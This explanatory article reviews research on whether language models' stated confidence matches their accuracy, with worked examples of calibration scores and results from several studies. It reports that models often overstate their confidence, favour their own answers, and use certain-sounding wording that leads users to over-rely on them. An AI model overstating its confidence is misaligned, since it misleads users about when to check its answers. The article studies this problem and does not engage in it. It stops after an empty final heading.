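# Are language models overconfident when they state how sure they are?

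## How is a language model's stated confidence obtained and scored?

A user can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how sure it is of an answer. The model's reply, either a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm certain", is its stated confidence, which research papers usually call "verbalized confidence". Several studies since 2023 have found that stated confidence tends to be too high and is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, while others have found more favourable results.

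*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. One of its sample questions is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round the result to a whole number. Suppose a model answers 107 and says it is 95% confident. The right answer is 85. The square root of 867 is 29.4448…, so the third decimal digit is 4, but rounding the root to 29.445 first gives a 5 and an answer of 107. A user who does not want to redo the calculation has only the 95% to go on. If answers marked 95% are right 95 times in 100, the user can accept them and spend time checking answers marked 50% or 60% instead. But if they are right only 60 times in 100, a user who trusts the stated confidence will skip checks worth making.

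### Three sources of confidence

Stated confidence is one of three common ways to put a figure on how sure a model is. Another uses the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Someone who can see these probabilities can multiply them along the answer. In the notation of *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the confidence is

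$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(\hat{a}_t \mid x, r, \hat{a}_{<t})$$

where *x* is the question, *r* is any reasoning the model wrote first, and the *â* are the *L* tokens of the answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, objected that this product mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer to a question about the first US president, but the probability is split between them, so either wording can get a low probability even when the model has no doubt about the fact. The reasoning *r* causes a different problem, because once a model has written out a calculation that ends in 107, it will usually give the token "107" a probability near 1, however bad the calculation was. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022),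 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and measuring the probability of the reply "True", which they called P(True).

The remaining source is consistency. A researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and counts how many replies agree with the answer in hand. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, define it as the share of replies that match:

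$$\text{consistency} = \frac{m}{M}$$

where *M* is the number of sampled replies and *m* is how many of them give the same answer as the one in hand. If five samples for the square-root question come back as 107, 107, 85, 107 and 86, the consistency of 107 is 3/5, or 0.6. The method costs *M* extra requests, and with five samples it can only produce six different values. For answers in free text somebody also has to decide when two wordings mean the same thing, a job that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, handed to another language model. And a model that makes the same rounding slip every time is perfectly consistent and wrong.

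Anyone with access to a chatbot can measure stated confidence and consistency, because both require only the text of its replies. Token probabilities are available only if the model's weights are free to download or the company running it returns the probabilities, and many companies don't. Xiong and colleagues gave this as a reason for their 2023 study, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned only text. Access still varies. The auditing tool in *LLM-FACETS* (2026) displays token probabilities for providers that return them, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. But Microsoft's documentation lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, also found that the programming interface for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for token probabilities.

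Do Rosario and Atef chose not to ask the model for a percentage instead, arguing that a self-reported number and a probability taken from the model's computation do not estimate the same thing. That seems right, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers some evidence for it by reporting an internal confidence signal that the answer's token probabilities do not account for. The stated number can still be useful, but researchers have to test it separately.

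### Asking for a number

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for how they ask a model for its confidence, including how they word the prompt and how many answers they sample. Studies commonly use four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Plain request | Give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 |
| Step by step | Write out its reasoning, then give the answer and the confidence |
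| Self-probing | Read the question and a proposed answer in a fresh chat, and rate how likely that answer is to be right |
| Top-K | Give its K best guesses, each with a probability |

Xiong and colleagues compared these, adding a note to each that defined confidence as how likely the answer is to be true. Self-probing is based on the observation that people tend to find mistakes in other people's work more easily than in their own. The top-K prompt comes from Tian and colleagues, who took the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. They drew on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives before committing to an answer. The plain and top-K prompts are still standard baselines. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses both, with two guesses for top-K, and adds a stricter version in which the probabilities must sum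 to 1 and the option "None of the above" receives the remaining probability.

Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Tian and colleagues point out that this rewards a model for concentrating probability on the favoured answer rather than for matching how often each answer is right. A chat model's token probabilities may therefore be misleading, even when the company makes them available.

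### Calibration and the ability to tell right from wrong

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers use several scores to measure how far a model is from calibration. In an example that shows how these scores differ, three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

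| Model | Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| C | 80% on five answers, four of them right; 40% on five, two of them right | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. For A that is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

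Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{n_1 g_1 + n_2 g_2 + \dots + n_K g_K}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *K* is the number of bins. The first bin holds *n*₁ answers and has a gap of *g*₁, and so on up to bin *K*. All of A's answers fall in one bin with a gap of 0.30. C's answers fall in two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in both, so its ECE is 0.

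AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A and B each give every answer the same confidence, so every pair ties and their AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. C has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. C's AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

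The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model A is off by 0.1 on six answers and by 0.9 on four, so its score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. The score depends on both calibration and how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A's score is higher by 0.3² = 0.09 because its stated confidence is 0.3 above its accuracy. C's score is lower than 0.24 by 0.2² = 0.04 because its two groups have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4, each 0.2 away from the average.

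A system can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which four answers to discard. Tian and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that guesses at random between two options, states 50% confidence every time, and has a perfect ECE.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than an inability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who has tested A on enough questions can turn it into B by reading every "90%" as "60%", and the correction will hold as long as new questions resemble the old ones. No such relabelling can turn B into C. A model can also separate its right and wrong answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it states 99% on all its right answers and 98% on all its wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the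 numbers, but anyone who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled.

One weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are grouped into bins. For example, a model might state 90% on five answers, two of them right, and 30% on five others, four of them right. In a single wide bin, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.5. The model's average overconfidence is also 0, even though it is right less often when it states higher confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

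The Brier score needs no bins, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues made it their main measure partly because a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. However, the term *q*(1 − *q*) shrinks as answers become more reliably right, so comparing Brier scores between models of different accuracy partly compares their accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% gets about 0.05, far better than C, even though its stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

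Some replies contain no usable number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal on their four-option questions as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. Phrases such as "I'm sure", which linguists call epistemic markers, also lack a number, so they need a further step before anyone can score them this way.

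### The first results, in 2022

In early work, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to state how sure it was of its answers to arithmetic problems. They collected its answers to about 10,000 questions built on addition and subtraction, measured its accuracy on each type of question, and trained it to give that accuracy as its confidence. These labels were crude because they didn't account for differences in difficulty within a type. As Lin and colleagues conceded, an easy question such as 10 × 10 could get a low number merely because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3.

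They then tested the trained model on other kinds of questions, including a set with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below a given limit. GPT-3 did much better on this set (its median accuracy was 65%, against 21% on the training questions), so a calibrated model had to raise its confidence. GPT-3 did, but not by enough. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant figure chosen to fit the training questions and the 0.37 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than the token probability (0.104). What GPT-3 had learned therefore carried over to new questions, but not reliably. Without the training, GPT-3 was visibly uncalibrated when the prompt contained only a few examples, but it came close to the trained version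 with 50.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used token probabilities to measure confidence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The models also answered trivia, arithmetic, programming and other questions, then judged their own answers by P(True). With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the judgments improved again when the model could see five of its own attempts. Models of every size judged answers written by smaller models more accurately than their own.

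The same paper includes two smaller experiments that are relevant to later work. Nearly all of the models had been trained only to predict text, but the researchers also looked briefly at one that had gone through RLHF. Its probabilities seemed very badly calibrated, but flattening them all by the same factor largely fixed this on three tests. The researchers also tried training a model to state in words, in steps of 10%, how confident it was that it could answer a question. Early attempts brought no major gains, and they switched to reading the estimate from an extra output attached to the model.

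In these studies, researchers trained the models for the task, gave them examples in the prompt, or read their token probabilities. Neither group simply asked a chat model, as the public would use it, for a percentage. A year later, Xiong and colleagues pointed out this gap in the work of Lin and colleagues and set out to fill it.

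## How does the way of asking change a model's overconfidence?

Xiong and colleagues first simply asked models for an answer and a number for how confident they were. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two openly available models, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (70 billion), on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, dates, counting, sports, general knowledge, law and business ethics. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and gave many wrong answers with 100% confidence. Newer models have since replaced all five, but later studies still build on the methods.

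| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 was the best of the five models on both scores, but its AUROC of 0.63 is still close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Its ECE ranged from 0.085 on business ethics to 0.31 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

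The fall in ECE from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks more impressive than it is, because ECE improves whenever accuracy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work this out for a model that states the same confidence *q* on every question and is right a share *a* of the time. If the model is overconfident, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a$$

Suppose two models state 95% confidence in every answer. One is right on 40% of questions and gets an ECE of 0.55, while the other is right on 80% and gets 0.15. The second model is more accurate, but its stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In 40 comparisons between pairs of more recent models, Yang and colleagues found that larger gains in accuracy tended to go with larger drops in ECE (a correlation of −0.67).

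### Better prompts, better answers

The same arithmetic explains much of what happened when Xiong and colleagues changed the prompt. With the plain request, which told the model to leave out any explanation, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81 on GSM8K. When asked to reason step by step, it answered much more accurately, getting 93.6% of the problems right, and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE therefore fell to 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which is close to ideal. But its AUROC fell to 0.5, because identical confidence in every answer gives no information about which answers to check.

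GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern on GSM8K. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10. When nearly all the error is overconfidence, accuracy plus ECE roughly equals average confidence, which gives 94% before and 90% after. ECE therefore fell mostly because accuracy rose, as stated confidence hardly changed. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

The next table averages the GPT-3.5 results over five of the datasets. One row shows a prompting method that asks the model for its confidence in each step of its reasoning and multiplies those confidences, so five steps at 95% give 77%.

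| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 51% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Step by step | 67% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Confidence in each step | 64% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Top-K | 45% | 0.18 or 0.25 | 0.65 |

The top-K prompt asks for several guesses with a probability for each. Its ECE is 0.178 in the paper's main text but 0.246 in an appendix. The main text and appendix have different entries for GSM8K and the date questions.

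Xiong and colleagues argued that prompts reduced ECE largely by making the answers more accurate. This is consistent with their results for the step-by-step prompt, but not for top-K. Top-K's accuracy was no higher than the plain request's on any of the five datasets, so the improvement must have come from lower stated confidence. On business ethics, for example, GPT-3.5 got 67% right with either prompt, but top-K cut its ECE from 0.23 to 0.12 and raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.73. Listing alternatives seems to have made the stated confidence more informative there. But this top-K prompt doesn't let the model write out its reasoning, and GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the GSM8K problems with it.

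No prompting method was best in every case. Top-K did best on GPT-3.5, while self-probing, in which the model rates a proposed answer in a fresh chat, had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" rather than "a confident GPT" barely changed its expected calibration error (0.28 versus 0.27).

### Asking more than once

Xiong and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times, with step-by-step reasoning, and measured its confidence by how consistent the answers were instead of by the number it stated. On GSM8K this raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927, by far the largest improvement in the study. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each depend on several facts, AUROC rose only from 0.598 to 0.608, and ECE got slightly worse.

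A likely reason for the difference is that some questions have more possible wrong answers than others. Two faulty calculations usually produce different numbers, so disagreement reveals the error, whereas two faulty arguments about a yes-or-no question have a good chance of reaching the same wrong answer. Professional law, which used multiple-choice questions, fell in between, with a rise from 0.522 to 0.656. Taking more samples, up to 13, improved the results further, but each extra sample helped less.

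The researchers also tried two ways of combining repeated answers with what the model states about them. Avg-Conf weights each sample by its stated confidence:

$$\text{Avg-Conf} = \frac{\text{total confidence of the samples that agree with the answer}}{\text{total confidence of all samples}}$$

The five replies to the square-root question were 107, 107, 85, 107 and 86, so the consistency of 107 is 0.6. If the model stated confidences of 90%, 95%, 60%, 85% and 50%, the Avg-Conf of 107 would be higher, at 270/380 or 0.71, because the stated confidence was lower for the other two answers. If the model had stated 95% every time, the weights would cancel and Avg-Conf would equal consistency.

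Pair-Rank ignores the percentages and uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses under the top-K prompt. It looks for the set of probabilities that best explains those orderings, assuming that answer *u* comes ahead of answer *v* with probability

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}$$

If 107 and 85 were the only guesses and 107 came first in four lists out of five, Pair-Rank would give it 0.8.

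With GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 across six datasets, against 0.120 for consistency alone. The ECE "as low as 0.028" in the paper's summary is for the sports questions only, and on law it was 0.153. Avg-Conf had the best AUROC on five of the six datasets but scored 0.41 on GSM8K, worse than chance, so its average was 0.669, the same as for consistency alone. Pair-Rank's average was only slightly higher, at 0.676. Combining the signals therefore improved GPT-4's calibration, but on average it barely improved how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

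### The case for stated confidence

Tian and colleagues reached a more favourable view in the same year. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of LLaMA 2 on three sets of short factual questions. TriviaQA has questions written by trivia enthusiasts, SciQ has exam-style science questions written by crowdworkers, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer to estimate the probability the model itself gave that answer.

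A single guess with a stated probability had a lower ECE than the ten samples in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and Claude 2 on SciQ. When the prompt asked for four guesses, stated confidence won in 14 of the 15, and the remaining one was almost a tie (0.075 against 0.074). It also needed one request where the sampling method needed ten. The GPT-4 results show how much depends on the questions:

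| ECE for GPT-4 | Ten samples | One guess, stated | Four guesses, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The paper is best known for the claim that stated confidence often cuts ECE by about half. When GPT-4 gave one guess, the reduction was more than half on TriviaQA, but it was smaller on the other two datasets and only 8% on SciQ. With four guesses, the reduction was roughly half or more on all three. Rescaling the stated numbers with a single correction, fitted on a fifth of the questions, also helped GPT-4 on the two harder datasets. With one guess, it lowered ECE to 0.084 on SciQ and 0.156 on TruthfulQA.

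Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, however, did not noticeably improve calibration. This would make sense if step-by-step prompts lower ECE mainly by raising accuracy, since writing out the reasoning should help less with recalling a fact than with solving a maths problem.

Asking for several guesses also helped a later model. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asking GPT-4.1 for two guesses on multiple-choice questions lowered ECE from 0.263 to 0.178 and raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.734. Qwen3-4B, a small model, benefited much less. Its ECE fell from 0.425 to 0.393, and its AUROC did not improve.

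### Where the two papers conflict

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both found GPT-4 overconfident outside easy trivia, and Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.350 for it on TruthfulQA, higher than any Xiong and colleagues measured for that model. They do disagree about which signal is better. Xiong and colleagues concluded that consistency beats stated confidence, whereas Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence usually beats the model's "conditional probabilities". Those probabilities were also a form of consistency, because they were shares of sampled answers.

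The samples came from very different prompts, though. Tian and colleagues asked for the shortest possible guess with no explanation, while Xiong and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step and state its confidence. Reasoning through a question repeatedly gives a model more chances to reach different answers, which matters most in arithmetic. Tian and colleagues did not test arithmetic and said they did not know whether their findings would extend to it.

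The two papers also use different scores. Tian and colleagues report an "AUC" that measures accuracy on only the most confident share of answers, averaged over all possible shares. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns its confidence at random would score about 0.9 on this measure but 0.5 on AUROC, the score that Xiong and colleagues use. GPT-4's AUC of 0.937 on TriviaQA therefore cannot be compared with the AUROC of 0.627 that Xiong and colleagues report.

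Tian and colleagues also describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, but judging by their published numbers, they seem to have used ordinary gaps. Squaring would make their figures look smaller, since a gap of 0.30 would count as only 0.09. For one of their methods on SciQ, a version of P(True), the rescaled ECE and the Brier score are both 0.309. With ordinary gaps, this would happen if the model gave nearly every answer 100%, because both scores would then be about equal to its error rate. With squared gaps, the two scores could match only if the answers in each bin were all right or all wrong.

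Much of the remaining conflict comes from which prompt stands for stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues' best-known comparison sets five step-by-step samples against one step-by-step answer, which is a weak version of stated confidence. The same table includes a single top-K answer:

| GPT-3.5, five datasets | ECE | AUROC | AUROC without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
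| One top-K answer | 0.178 | 0.652 | 0.669 |
| Consistency of five samples | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.681 |

Asking once for several guesses (top-K) matches measuring consistency across five samples on ECE and, with GSM8K excluded, nearly matches it on AUROC. The paper gives two ECE figures for top-K, and this comparison uses the lower one. But on StrategyQA, law and business ethics, where both versions of the results agree, top-K had a lower ECE than consistency every time. So the advantage of sampling in this study was mostly on maths problems. On other questions, top-K did nearly as well with a fifth of the requests, though it was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning.

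Whether consistency or stated confidence works better can depend on the score used to compare them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Consistency correlated more strongly with being right (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. With only 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

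### Changing the measurement and keeping the answer

Studies that change the prompt usually change the answers too, which makes it hard to know what caused a difference in confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoided this by collecting each answer and its stated confidence once, with Tian and colleagues' prompt, and keeping both fixed. They then calculated the answer's token probability after different introductory texts. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, for 20 settings in total.

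When the answer followed the bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the full prompt that had produced it, token probability's average AUROC rose to 0.757, higher than that of stated confidence. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only cases where the statistical uncertainty was small enough to tell which signal was better both times. The average token probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73, so the same answers looked underconfident after the bare question and overconfident after the full prompt.

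Most of the change came from the instructions rather than the request for a confidence. Telling the model to give a short guess was enough to erase the average lead of stated confidence. The choice of baseline prompt, which a reader could easily overlook, can therefore reverse the result. This doesn't settle which of the 2023 papers was right, because their main comparisons used samples from larger models.

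Stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that it was not very stable across different wordings of the request, although larger models were steadier. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed only the scale. For all the models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100.

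### Whose answer is it?

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with one of the four options at a time as the proposed answer. Each option appeared once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message. Each time, the model rated its confidence that the option was correct as a percentage.

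On average, the models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher when an answer appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the largest LLaMA model to 35 points for Qwen3-30B, and was 11 points in a separate test with GPT-5.2. Deference to the user would not explain this difference, because it would have made the models more confident in the user's answers. Only one of the four options for a question can be right, so their percentages should add up to 100%. Across the study's three ways of measuring confidence, the average totals ran from about 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's.

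Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, this lowered ECE by 0.18 on average. But three of every four options were wrong, so anything that lowered all of an overconfident model's percentages would have improved its ECE. It is less clear whether the change also helps users pick out wrong answers. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may explain part of the effect.

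Kim and Kang found a smaller bias that does not depend on such labels. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave that answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, even though the prompt did not identify the source of either. The model may rate an answer higher simply because it would have given the same one. If so, hiding the author can remove only part of the bias.

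These results suggest one reason self-probing helped GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues' prompt put the proposed answer in the user's message of a new chat, much as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend. Tian and colleagues tested nearly the opposite, having GPT-3.5 give one guess and then rate it in the next turn of the same chat. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.131, compared with 0.068 when it gave the guess and the probability together. Neither comparison isolates the effect of who appears to have written the answer. The self-probing prompt, for example, also asked the model to reason about the answer before rating it.

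## Do words such as "I'm sure" track what a model knows?

People in conversation say "I'm sure" or "maybe" more often than they give a percentage, and chatbots can also use such phrases. These epistemic markers include strengtheners, which signal certainty, and weakeners, which signal doubt. To judge a marker, researchers have to work out how often answers that use it are right and what readers take it to mean.

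In an early study, *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added phrases such as "I'm sure" to the prompt and measured how the model's accuracy changed. They did not test what models say about their own confidence.

### Markers in the prompt

The researchers gave each model a question and the start of an answer, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had the model complete it. They wrote 50 such openings and tried them on four sets of questions: trivia, Google searches, clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the capitals of 53 countries. If a model linked words of certainty with true statements, it should have answered correctly more often after "I'm certain it's" than after "maybe it's".

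GPT-3 was less accurate after expressions of certainty (strengtheners), averaging 40%, than after expressions of uncertainty (weakeners), averaging 47%. On questions about capitals, the gap was 17 percentage points, and GPT-3 got only 14% right after "We realize it's", although it got 100% right after many other openings. Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that whatever follows is true, accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

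Phrases that weaken a claim led to more correct answers than phrases that strengthen it, but often no more than leaving the phrase out. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 62.5% right with the bare question and 42% after "I'm certain it's". Only "Online says it's" beat the bare question there, at 66%. The effect was smaller in stronger models. The gap between hedges such as "maybe" and boosters such as "undoubtedly" was 7.6 points for GPT-3 and 2.9 points for GPT-4 (82.2% against 79.3%).

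Putting percentages in the prompt gave similar results. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered 57% of a sample of 50 TriviaQA questions correctly. The percentage in the prompt was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer would be right, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 was overconfident, because the researchers chose the percentage. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt contained a figure between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%.

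### An explanation from training text

Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They counted phrases of certainty and uncertainty in the part that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The rows without "I know" and "I think" are the published totals minus the counts for those phrases.

| Uses per million words | In questions | In answers |
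|---|---|---|
| Phrases of certainty | 280 | 104 |
| The same, without "I know" | 34 | 35 |
| Phrases of uncertainty | 222 | 436 |
| The same, without "I think" | 60 | 134 |

People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people answering often write "I think" to be polite. A model trained on this text could learn that words of certainty tend to come from someone who doesn't have the answer. Phrases of certainty are more common in questions than in answers, but "I know" accounts for the whole difference. The evidence on uncertainty is stronger, because phrases of uncertainty are about twice as common in answers as in questions, even when "I think" is excluded.

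The researchers also read 100 uses of "100%" in the Pile. The writer negated it in 44, and half of those expressed uncertainty (as in "I'm not 100% sure"). Only three of the 100 expressed complete certainty. Percentages in the Pile cluster at round values, which could also be why Xiong and colleagues saw so many multiples of 5 in stated confidence.

These findings fit the idea that GPT-3 imitated how people use these words and did not use them to report how likely an answer was to be right. But the counts cannot prove this without an experiment that trains models on texts with different mixes of markers and compares the results.

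In a smaller experiment, the researchers had GPT-3 add markers to its own answers after seeing 50 examples. When the examples taught it to add a strengthener (an expression of certainty) to its more probable answers, it was right 80% of the time with the strengthener and 79% without. When they taught it to add a weakener (an expression of doubt) to its less probable answers, it was right 74% of the time with the weakener and 83% without. GPT-3's weakeners therefore tracked its accuracy slightly and its strengtheners hardly at all, though the test used only 100 questions.

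### Markers that models write themselves

In a follow-up, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested markers in models' own answers on a much larger scale. They gave nine GPT, LLaMA 2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 49 prompts. One prompt contained only the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other 40 asked the model to say how certain it was, with or without reasoning.

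When given only the question, the models almost never used a marker. The share of answers with one was 5% according to the paper's text and 0% according to its table. When the prompt asked for an expression of certainty, the share rose to 65%, and six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners.

Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the words held some information about accuracy. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers and weakeners in 14%, averaged over all the prompts except the bare question. If a strengthener counts as high confidence and a weakener as low, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.60 among answers that had either. That is close to the 0.63 that Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-4's percentages.

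Even these figures may overstate how well an individual model's wording tracks its accuracy, because they pool all nine models. Two of the smaller ones, LLaMA 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners than strengtheners. If they also made more mistakes than the other models, answers with weakeners would be less accurate on average even if no single model's wording was related to whether its answers were right.

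### What users make of them

Whether 53% accuracy after "I'm sure" counts as overconfidence depends on what readers expect from the phrase. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine getting help with trivia from an AI agent called Marvin. They saw a question about an obscure capital city and only the opening words of Marvin's answer, then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up.

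| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| Strengtheners, on average | 89% |
| Plain statements, on average | 86% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| Weakeners, on average | 10% |

People relied on plain statements almost as often as on statements expressing certainty. This matters more than the models' preference for strengtheners, because models mostly give plain statements unless someone asks for a marker of certainty or uncertainty. A user who reads "The answer is (A)" will probably take it as confident, even though the model expressed no confidence.

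Three further versions each had 25 new participants, who saw Marvin's whole answer and found out after each of 50 rounds whether it was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. In the first version the markers were always accurate, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and in the third it gave five hesitant right ones. The markers were accurate in the remaining 30 rounds.

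| Right choices | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five overconfident answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five underconfident answers | 66% | 98% |

The low scores in the first 20 rounds are unsurprising, since five of the markers were misleading and anyone who simply followed them would have scored 75%. The later rounds are more informative because people recovered completely from early underconfidence but kept making mistakes after early overconfidence, even though the markers had become accurate.

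The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. They also chose questions people were unlikely to know the answer to, so participants had little besides the wording to go on. Someone who knows the subject would probably rely less on the wording.

A follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), extended the work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models often used confident wording in wrong answers in these languages too. Users relied heavily on the models in every language, though the degree of reliance differed significantly between languages.

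### Why models avoid "maybe"

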